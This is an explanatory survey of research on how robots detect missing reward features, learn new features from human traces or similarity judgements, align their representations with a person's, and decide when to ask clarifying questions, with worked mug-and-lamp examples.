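A robot can sometimes tell that a feature is missing, because the person's behaviour doesn't make sense under any weights. Suppose three mugs stand one, two and three steps from the sink, and the distance dᵢ is the robot's only feature. The robot models the user's choice as

P(mug i | θ, β) = e^{−βθdᵢ} / Σⱼ e^{−βθdⱼ}

If θ is 1, the user prefers mugs near the sink, and if θ is −1, far from it. β measures how consistently the user follows that preference. At β = 0 the user chooses at random, and at very large β the user always picks the preferred option.

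If the user takes the nearest mug, θ = 1 gives that choice a probability of 33% at β = 0 and 95% at β = 3, so the evidence favours a high β. If the user takes the middle mug, both values of θ give that choice a probability of 33% at β = 0 and only 5% at β = 3. The evidence then favours β = 0, meaning the choice looks random given the robot's features. A user who always takes the clean mug, wherever it stands, will look random to the robot.

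Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, use β as a measure of the robot's confidence in its own features. The robot keeps a joint probability b(θ, β) and updates it after each thing x that the person does:

b′(θ, β) ∝ P(x | θ, β) · b(θ, β)

Most methods fix β in advance, so the robot has to attribute whatever the person does to some θ. Here the robot estimates β too, and if the most probable β is below a threshold for every θ, it can ignore the input or stop and ask. The weight vector θ must have length 1, because doubling θ and halving β would otherwise leave the probabilities unchanged.

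The researchers had 12 people guide a real robot arm by hand as it carried a cup of coffee from a shelf to a table, past a laptop. The robot's features were the efficiency of the movement, closeness to the table and distance from the laptop.

When people kept the cup away from the laptop, 10 of the 12 demonstrations gave the robot high confidence in the right weights. When people kept the cup away from their own body, a feature missing from the robot's list, its confidence was low for all weights. But when the arm started from a different place, some of the movements that avoided the person's body also avoided the laptop, so the robot inferred with high confidence that the laptop mattered.

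The same would happen in the kitchen if the clean mug were always the one nearest the sink. The robot would infer θ = 1 with a high β and would not detect that a feature was missing. The confidence estimate reveals a missing feature only if the person's behaviour sometimes separates that feature from the listed ones.

It can also raise a false alarm. People trying to keep the cup close to the table lowered it gradually, but the robot's formula favoured dropping to table height at once. A single demonstration therefore looked inconsistent, although all 12 together indicated the right feature.

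### Ignoring a push that makes no sense

The robot can also apply the estimate while it works, when someone pushes its arm to correct it. The full calculation is too slow for this, so Bobu and colleagues use a shortcut:

β̂ = k / (2λ(‖u‖² − ‖u*‖²))

Here u is the person's push, u* is the smallest push that would have changed the robot's features by the same amount, k is the number of joints the push can act on, and λ is how much the person dislikes effort. Suppose the robot's only feature is height above the table, and treat the push as a simple force. Someone who pushes down with 5 newtons and sideways with 1 uses a squared effort of 26 when 25 would have been enough, a difference of 1. Someone who pushes down with 1 newton and sideways with 5 uses the same squared effort when 1 would have been enough, a difference of 25. β̂ is then 25 times smaller, so the robot can infer that the push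 was probably about something other than height.

The robot then changes its weights by

θ̂′ = θ̂ − αp(Φ_D − Φ_R),

where Φ_R and Φ_D are the features of its planned path before and after the push, α is the size of the step, and p is the probability that its features can explain the push. An ordinary learner sets p to 1. The researchers worked out how p depends on β̂ from the pushes of another 12 people, whose intentions they knew.

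In a final experiment, 12 people corrected the arm in four tasks, using both methods for each. In two of the tasks, the feature they had to correct was missing from the robot's list. In those tasks, the new method ended up significantly closer to the desired behaviour than the ordinary one. When the feature was on the list, the two did about equally well. People also reported significantly less unwanted learning with the new method. They did not rate it as significantly better at doing the task or at understanding what they wanted, which is unsurprising, since it ignores a correction about the cup's angle rather than straightening the cup.

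The estimate works because the robot has few features, so many things a person might do don't fit any setting of its weights. With a more flexible reward, some setting will explain almost any single demonstration. Bobu and colleagues call this a fundamental problem that only more, and more varied, input can reduce. A large neural network that reads the whole camera image could probably be fitted to explain the choice of the middle mug.

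### Teaching the missing feature

Once the robot detects that it lacks a feature, the person can teach it that feature. In *Feature Expansive Reward Learning* (Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues, 2020), people teach one feature at a time with feature traces, guiding the arm from a state in which the feature is strong to one in which it is absent. To teach closeness to a laptop, they start with the gripper above the laptop and move it away until they are comfortable with the distance.

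1. The robot receives a correction and finds that β̂ is below the threshold.
2. It asks the person for several traces.
3. It trains a small network φ(s) to give each state in a trace a higher value than the states after it. The network also learns to give all the starting states similar values, and likewise all the final states.
4. It adds φ to its list with a weight of zero, returns to the original correction, and uses it to update the weights.

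Each trace supplies a lot of data because every pair of states in it is a comparison. A trace of 39 states, the average length in the experiments, contains 741 pairs, so ten such traces give more than 7,000.

The researchers compared learning a reward from traces with inverse reinforcement learning from full demonstrations of the task. In three tasks on a real robot arm, the robot's list lacked one of the features that mattered. The reward learned from traces was closer to the true reward at every amount of data, although the demonstrations contained more states. An expert provided both the traces and the demonstrations.

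In a second study, 12 people with technical backgrounds taught three features in a simulator, using ten traces for each. Their features were somewhat less accurate than the experts', though not significantly so, and far better than untrained ones. Rewards built on these features still outperformed those learned from the experts' demonstrations. However, the researchers told people which feature to teach and did not test whether someone who has just pushed the arm away in annoyance can name and demonstrate what was bothering them.

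*Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features* (2022) describes the method at greater length and also covers teaching every feature first, then using demonstrations to teach how the features combine.

Carla, who is blind and needs the sugar bowl to the left of the mug, could give feature traces by guiding the robot's arm, with the bowl in its gripper, from the left of the mug to the right. In these experiments, the robot's input was 27 numbers giving the positions of its joints and the objects and the orientation of its gripper, so a similar robot could compute which side of the mug the bowl is on. But it could not learn "clean" from any number of traces, because a clean mug and a dirty one in the same place produce the same 27 numbers. It would need a camera that can see into the mug.

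The laptop also has to move between traces, as in the 2026 study of environment edits, or the network may learn a region of the table instead of the laptop.

### Asking which movements are alike

People don't have to name a feature to reveal it. In *SIRL* (2023), a person looks at three robot movements and picks the two that are most alike. The system trains an embedding φ so that the similar pair lies closer together than either does to the third. With d as the squared distance between two embeddings, the standard penalty for a reference movement A, a similar one P and a different one N is

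max(0, d(A, P) − d(A, N) + m),

where m is a margin. Neither of the two similar movements is the natural reference, so each takes a turn as A.

Suppose the three scenes show a clean mug on the left of the table, a clean mug on the right and a dirty mug on the left. A user who pairs the two clean mugs pushes the embedding to represent cleanliness more and position less, but a user could equally pair the two mugs on the left. Similarity judgements reflect what people notice, which may include the lamp. *SIRL* deliberately leaves out what people want so that one embedding can serve many later tasks. The robot still has to learn which parts of the embedding matter for the mug task.

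### A definition of alignment

Bobu and colleagues, in their 2024 survey, define how well a robot's description of a scene, φ_R, matches a person's, φ_H:

ψ(φ_R, φ_H) = −min_F Σ_s ‖Fᵀφ_R(o_R) − φ_H(o_H)‖² − λ · dim(φ_R)

The sum runs over all states s, or sequences of states, and o_R and o_H are what the robot and the person observe of them. F is a table of weights that translates the robot's features into the person's. The first term is the error left after the best translation, and the second is a penalty of λ for each number in the robot's description. A higher ψ means better alignment.

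In this example, the only states are the twenty mugs, all on the coaster. The person's features are "on the coaster" and "clean", and the robot's are "on the coaster" and "near the sink". The best translation from the robot's features to the person's estimates "clean" as 0.1 + 0.8n, where n is 1 for a mug near the sink and 0 otherwise. Its squared error is 1.8, so ψ = −1.8 − 2λ. Replacing "near the sink" with "clean" raises ψ to −2λ, and adding the lamp as a third feature lowers it to −3λ. A description that keeps all 4,096 pixels of a greyscale image scores −4,096λ at best.

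The translation has to be a weighted sum because a more complicated one would need many labelled examples, which the person would have to supply. Raw pixels therefore score badly even when they contain all the relevant information. The survey adds that people should be able to understand the robot's description, a requirement the formula doesn't include.

No one can calculate ψ exactly, because no one can write down φ_H, and the survey does not offer a practical way to maximize ψ. It does compare a few studies that measured something similar. In one, features that people taught one at a time had a third of the error of the raw input, but noisy taught features did no better than the raw input. In another, embeddings trained on people's similarity judgements usually matched the person's features better than embeddings trained without human input, but they did badly with too few judgements.

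### Aligning camera images through preferences

*What Matters to You?* (Tian, Xu and colleagues, 2023) avoids the need to know φ_H. It defines two encoders as aligned if, for any three videos, they agree on whether the first is closer to the second or the third.

Their method, RAPL, has a person rank three videos by preference and adjusts the last layer of a pretrained image encoder to fit the rankings. For videos i, j and k, ranked from best to worst, it maximizes

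e^{−d(i, j)} / (e^{−d(i, j)} + e^{−d(i, k)}),

where d is the distance between two videos. To compute d, it matches the frames of one video to those of the other at the lowest total cost, a technique called optimal transport. The robot then earns a reward for producing frames that match those of a few good demonstrations. All the human feedback goes into deciding what the encoder should store, and none into the reward directly.

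In one simulated task, an arm had to push two objects to a goal region together, because the user disliked it moving them one at a time. With 150 rankings, a robot trained on RAPL's reward succeeded about 70% of the time, roughly the same as one trained on the true reward. Every alternative, including several pretrained encoders and ordinary preference learning from the same 150 rankings, succeeded about 10% of the time or less. With 25 rankings, RAPL still succeeded about 45% of the time.

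Tian and colleagues made a harder version with more objects, in which the user wanted the arm to push only the rectangular blocks and colour was irrelevant. RAPL reached about 65%, again close to the result with the true reward. In the original task, a reward learned from videos of one model of arm also worked for another model.

A simpler test had an off-limits zone. One of the baselines scored each frame by its distance to a goal image in an embedding space. It gave high rewards to videos in which the robot crossed the zone, because the frames looked more and more like the goal image and that image did not show the route.

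The rankings came from a program that applied the true reward. The controllers also received exact positions instead of images, which makes the comparison between rewards fairer but omits much of the difficulty of a real kitchen. Ranking videos would also be useless to Carla. *Maximizing Alignment with Minimal Feedback* (2024) also uses preferences to align a robot's visual representation with its user. It points out that an earlier method needed a reward for every image, which doesn't help when the robot has to learn the reward.

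### Does a robot need human-like features at all?

A robot may not need to be taught the person's features explicitly. The raw camera image contains every feature the camera can see, so a large enough network with enough data could learn the right behaviour without anyone specifying the features. Bobu and colleagues acknowledge in their survey that such networks perform well on the tasks they train on. Tian and colleagues found that doubling the rankings from 150 to 300 improved ordinary preference learning, and they accept that more feedback could eventually make it work. The robot that fed a person without seeing the food shows that a controller can behave well without a feature the person cares about. Teaching a robot features badly can also be no better than teaching it none.

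On this view, matching a person's features is mainly a way to save data. The savings can be large: RAPL with 150 rankings still beat ordinary preference learning with 300 by 75%. Bobu and colleagues estimate that training a network on the raw input to work across varied conditions takes thousands of demonstrations per task, far more than a person will give for a task like putting a mug on a coaster.

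As with the clean mugs that were always blue, more data helps only if it separates the relevant feature from the others that appear with it. Tien and colleagues' networks had the features they needed and more than 50,000 comparisons, but the robots still spun, flailed or moved the spoon past the mouth. Those networks were small, and the comparisons came from one way of generating movements, so larger models with broader data may do better.

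## When should the robot ask instead of guessing?

If every goal photo shows a clean blue mug, the robot can't tell from the photos whether the color matters, however many it sees. It can find out with one question, by asking whether a clean white mug would do. But questions take up the user's time, and a robot that asked about every feature in a goal photo would be more trouble than doing the task by hand.

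### Weighing a mistake against a question

The robot should ask when the expected loss from its best guess is greater than the penalty for asking. Suppose the mug photo shows the lamp on, the lamp in the kitchen is off, and the robot has to decide whether to switch it on. Asking a question has a penalty of 1. Leaving the lamp off has a loss of 10 if the user needs it to read, and switching it on has a loss of 2 if the user doesn't want it. If p is the probability that the lamp must be on, the expected loss is 10p for leaving it off and 2(1 − p) for switching it on. Both exceed 1 when p is between 0.1 and 0.5, so the robot should ask in that range.

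| Evidence about the lamp | p | Loss if left off | Loss if switched on | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The instruction doesn't mention it, and 9 in 10 users who want it on would | 9% | 0.9 | 1.8 | Leave it off |
| The instruction doesn't mention it, and half of such users would | 33% | 3.3 | 1.3 | Ask |
| Two lamp-on photos, from a population where 19% of users would vary the lamp | 55% | 5.5 | 0.9 | Switch it on |

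When deciding whether to ask, the robot should consider how much harm a wrong guess would do, as well as how uncertain it is. It asks at 33% but not at 55%, even though 55% is closer to even odds, because switching the lamp on unnecessarily does little harm.

The rule works less well for Carla, who needs the sugar bowl on the left. If one user in a hundred is like her, the robot should ask about the bowl only if a mistake is more than a hundred times as bad as answering a question. But the robot can reuse the answer. Suppose it does the task every day for 100 days, and answering a question counts as a loss of 1 and each mistake as a loss of 10. The expected loss from never asking is then 0.01 × 10 × 100 = 10, so the robot should ask on the first day. Carla would probably complain before the hundredth day, which lowers the expected loss.

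Lu, Xiao and Hsu (2026), in *MIGU*, built a version of this rule into a robot that follows spoken instructions and pointing gestures. Acting at once is worth the probability of the most likely target times the reward for success. Asking is worth

V(question) = −C + Σ_y P(y) · V(act after answer y),

where C is the cost of the question and y is yes or no. The robot asks if the best available question is worth more than acting. In one trial, the two leading bottles had probabilities of 0.54 and 0.41. Scaled to add up to 1, these are 0.57 and 0.43, so a question that tells the bottles apart is worth asking unless it costs more than 43% of the reward.

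### Which question to ask

The best question is usually the one that splits the probability of the remaining goal sets most evenly. Suppose the robot shows the user a picture and asks whether it shows the finished task. Let q be the total probability of the goal sets that contain the picture. The user says yes with probability q, which rules out goal sets with total probability 1 − q, and no with probability 1 − q, which rules out goal sets with total probability q. On average, the answer rules out 2q(1 − q) of the probability, which is largest when q is one half.

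Eight goal sets remain after the instruction "put a clean mug on the coaster", and they differ in whether the lamp, the bowl and the window light matter. If all eight are equally likely, the robot can rule out half of them by asking whether a picture with only the lamp changed meets the goal, because that picture belongs to four of the sets. A picture with all three changed belongs to only one, so asking about it rules out 22% of the sets on average.

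But if each feature has only a 10% chance of mattering, the single change rules out 18% on average and the triple change 40%. A robot that expects most features to be irrelevant should therefore change many at once. If the user says yes to the triple change, one question settles all three features, though a user who overlooks one of the changes may say yes by mistake.

The robot should ask about a feature only if the answer could change what it does. Half of the possible goal sets may require the window light to match the goal image and half may not, but the robot can't control sunlight, so asking about it would waste the user's time.

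### Showing an altered scene

Peng, Netanyahu and colleagues (2023), in *Diagnosis, Feedback, Adaptation*, use altered scenes to find out which features a robot should ignore. Their example is a robot that learned to fetch ceramic and metal mugs and crashes when asked for a glass one. Their method, DFA, has four steps:

1. The user demonstrates the right behaviour once.
2. Software searches for the smallest change to the scene that would have made the robot act as the user did, such as replacing the glass mug with a ceramic one.
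3. The user watches the robot succeed in the altered scene and says whether the changed feature should matter.
4. If it shouldn't, the system copies the demonstration with every other value of that feature and retrains the robot on the copies.

A pilot study with five people showed why users need this help even when they answer in words. When they had to pick the relevant features from a list without seeing altered scenes, none did better than chance. Two chose too many because they weren't sure how the features would affect the robot, and the other three left some out. Given "pick up the object and put it on the blue pan", for example, they chose the goal's colour but not its shape, because the goal was already a pan and they didn't imagine it being anything else.

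In the main study, 20 people gave 240 responses on three simulated tasks. They were significantly better at identifying the cause of a failure after seeing the altered scene than after seeing the failure alone. When the changed feature mattered, as when the goal was the blue object and the altered scene showed a red one, they rejected the change 79% of the time. The other 21% of those answers would have taught the robot to ignore a relevant feature.

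The participants judged goals that the researchers had given them, and a program provided the demonstrations. DFA also needs a list of features that might change and software that can edit them. The robot could ask about the lamp only if the lamp were on the list.

### Asking for the reason

A robot can also ask why a user prefers one result to another. Suppose the user prefers a kitchen with a clean mug, the lamp on and the bowl on the left to one with a dirty mug, the lamp off and the bowl on the right. Any of the three features could explain the choice. If the user answers "because the mug is clean", the robot can infer that the other two didn't matter.

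Peng, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Pragmatic Feature Preferences*, turn that inference into extra training data. Their system swaps the values of the unmentioned features between the two examples and keeps the user's preference the same. With k unmentioned features there are 2^k − 1 possible swaps, so one answer about the kitchens, which have two such features, yields three more comparisons.

The swaps use only values that appear in the two examples, so if the lamp is on in both kitchens, no swap turns it off. Ben wants the lamp on but wouldn't think to mention it in that case, and the restriction keeps the system from wrongly concluding that he would accept it off.

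In a simulated task, users chose between mushrooms with six features. The method learned accurate rewards from fewer comparisons than ordinary preference learning, and its advantage was largest when only one feature mattered. The researchers then divided 36 people into three groups of 12. One group only compared mushrooms, the second also compared them feature by feature, and the third did both and described the important features in words.

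The second group found the task harder, took longer and was more frustrated than the first. The third group did not differ significantly from the first on any of these measures. This is puzzling because the third group apparently had the most to do, but with 12 people per group it may be chance. The participants also knew which features mattered, because they had been told exactly how to score a mushroom. The people in the DFA pilot had to work out which features mattered for themselves and couldn't.

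### Finding the cases that divide the candidates

Users don't have to think about features if the robot asks only whether a picture shows success. The robot then has to find pictures that would count as success under some of its hypotheses but not others. *Diversify and Disambiguate* (Lee, Yao and Finn, 2022) gives the example of an image classifier trained on cows standing on grass and camels standing on sand. The classifier could be recognizing the animal or the background, and the label for one picture of a cow in the desert would settle which.

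The DivDis method trains one network with several outputs, called heads, each of which acts as a separate classifier. Every head has to classify the labelled examples correctly. On a second set of pictures, which have no labels, training pushes the heads' answers towards statistical independence. Making the heads disagree wouldn't be enough, because a head that always gives the opposite answer to another relies on the same features. Training several ordinary classifiers wouldn't work well either, because they tend to pick up the same simple features.

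DivDis then ranks the unlabelled pictures by how much the heads disagree,

Σ_{i≠j} |f_i(x) − f_j(x)|,

where f_i(x) is head i's answer for picture x. A person labels the few pictures at the top, and the system keeps the head that gets the most of them right. In tests where the misleading feature matched the label in every training example, DivDis with 4 labels did better than two methods that used 128 labels to retrain a classifier.

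Lee and colleagues tested only image and text classification, but a robot's success classifier has the same problem. If the lamp was on in every success photo and off in every failure photo, one head might learn to check where the mug is and another whether the lamp is on. The robot could then search its own camera recordings for a picture of the mug on the coaster with the lamp off, and ask the user whether that counts as done.

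This works only if such a picture exists. If the robot has never seen a clean white mug, for example, it would have to stage or generate one. The method also needs a head that has learned the right feature. Lee and colleagues used two heads in most tests, and two heads can't represent eight goal sets. If both are wrong, the labels can only show which is better.

### Robots that ask in words

Most recent systems ask in words, usually about which object the user means. In *Robotic Task Ambiguity Resolution via Natural Language Interaction*, Chisari, von Hartz and colleagues (2025) trained a vision-language model called AmbResVLM to do this. It lists the objects an instruction refers to and decides whether the instruction is ambiguous in the current scene. If so, it writes a question and uses the answer to locate the right object.

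On a real arm, success over three tasks rose from 69.6% to 97.1%. But the 69.6% came from a baseline that matched objects by appearance and couldn't take instructions. In a quarter of the trials, the user wanted a different object from the one in the demonstrations, such as the yellow cup instead of the blue one, and the baseline nearly always took the wrong one. Without those trials, the baseline averages 89%, compared with 97%. No condition gave the robot the instruction without also letting it ask questions, so the results don't show that asking caused the gain.

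AmbResVLM is also poor at deciding when to ask. On photos of real rooms, it flagged 78% of the ambiguous instructions, but only 48% of its flags were correct. The researchers describe their dataset as balanced. If that means half the test cases were ambiguous, the model also flagged about 85% of the clear instructions, and each of those flags would lead to a needless question.

Other models make the opposite mistake. Cecchinato, Inadumi and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Isn't Resolving*, tested five vision-language models on Japanese instructions paired with a robot's view of a room. The two best models detected the ambiguity in 93% to 100% of instructions with incomplete wording, such as "put it on the table", but in only 33% to 55% of those with clear wording that fitted several objects, such as "pass me the mug" with two mugs in view.

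*Scene Graph-Based Ambiguity Resolution in Robotic Task Planning* (Rana, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) had a language model look up the objects in a scene and their relations before deciding whether to ask. In simulation, the better of its two versions detected 99% of vague instructions and 96% of cases in which the object was missing, but 77% of cases in which several objects matched. It completed 51% of the cases with several matches, while an older method completed 62%. When two red blocks are present, the model can pick one at random and carry on, but it has to stop if the block is missing.

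The MIGU robot asked at most one yes-or-no question per task. In a test of eight tasks with three runs each, allowing it to ask raised the number of successful plans from 20 to 22 out of 24 (83.3% to 91.7%). Its probabilities come partly from a vision-language model's stated confidence, which Lu and colleagues acknowledge is not calibrated, meaning that answers given with 70% confidence may not be right 70% of the time. The robot can therefore follow the ask-or-act rule exactly and still ask at the wrong times.

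KnowNo, an earlier system that both Chisari's and Rana's teams discuss, uses conformal prediction to decide when to ask. The designers collect cases in which they know the right action and record the model's confidence in that action. They set a threshold that this confidence passed in, say, 90% of those cases. In a new case, the robot keeps every action above the threshold and asks if more than one remains. The right action is among those kept about 90% of the time if new cases resemble the old ones.

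That guarantee is an average over cases, so it can hold even if the robot is wrong about Carla every time. It also doesn't limit needless questions. In Chisari and colleagues' test on real rooms, only 47% of KnowNo's flags were correct, even though it was given the true list of objects.

A robot can answer some questions without the user. *Active Perception for Embodied Disambiguation* (2026) separates unclear intentions from missing observations, and lets the robot look again before it asks. If the robot can't see whether a mug is clean inside, it is missing an observation and can tilt the mug towards its camera. Another look won't show whether the user minds a dirty mug, because that is an unclear intention. *The Yes-Man Syndrome* (2026), a benchmark of whether robots hold back when they should, includes private preferences among the things a robot cannot know from an image.

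All of these systems work from an instruction and a view of the current scene, and MIGU also uses pointing. None takes a goal image, so none asks which parts of a photo the user meant. The altered-scene question would work well for this. An image editor could turn off the lamp in the user's photo, and the robot could ask whether that kitchen would also be acceptable. Carla, who is blind, would need the question in words.

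### When the answer is wrong

The lamp calculation and MIGU both assume that an answer removes the uncertainty, but real answers can be mistaken or unclear. If the robot asks "Should the lamp be on?" and the user says "It's fine", this could mean that the lamp should stay off or that it doesn't matter. AmbResVLM resolved ambiguities correctly from the user's reply in 75% of tests on real rooms.

Suppose a fraction e of answers are wrong, whichever answer is correct, and the robot does as the user says. At p = 1/3, its expected loss after asking is

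(1/3) · e · 10 + (2/3) · e · 2 ≈ 4.7e.

If one answer in five is wrong, roughly the error rate in the DFA study when the feature mattered, the expected loss after asking is 0.93. The expected loss from guessing is 1.33, so asking reduces it by only 0.40, which doesn't justify the penalty of 1 for asking. If one answer in twenty is wrong, asking reduces the expected loss by 1.10, so the robot should ask.

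A question that is easy to answer can be more useful than one that would rule out more goals if answered correctly. *Adaptive Question Generation for Ambiguous Robot Instructions* (2026) chooses questions by how much they are expected to reveal and how easily people can answer them. Its questions distinguish objects by colour, size, shape, material, printed text and illustrations.
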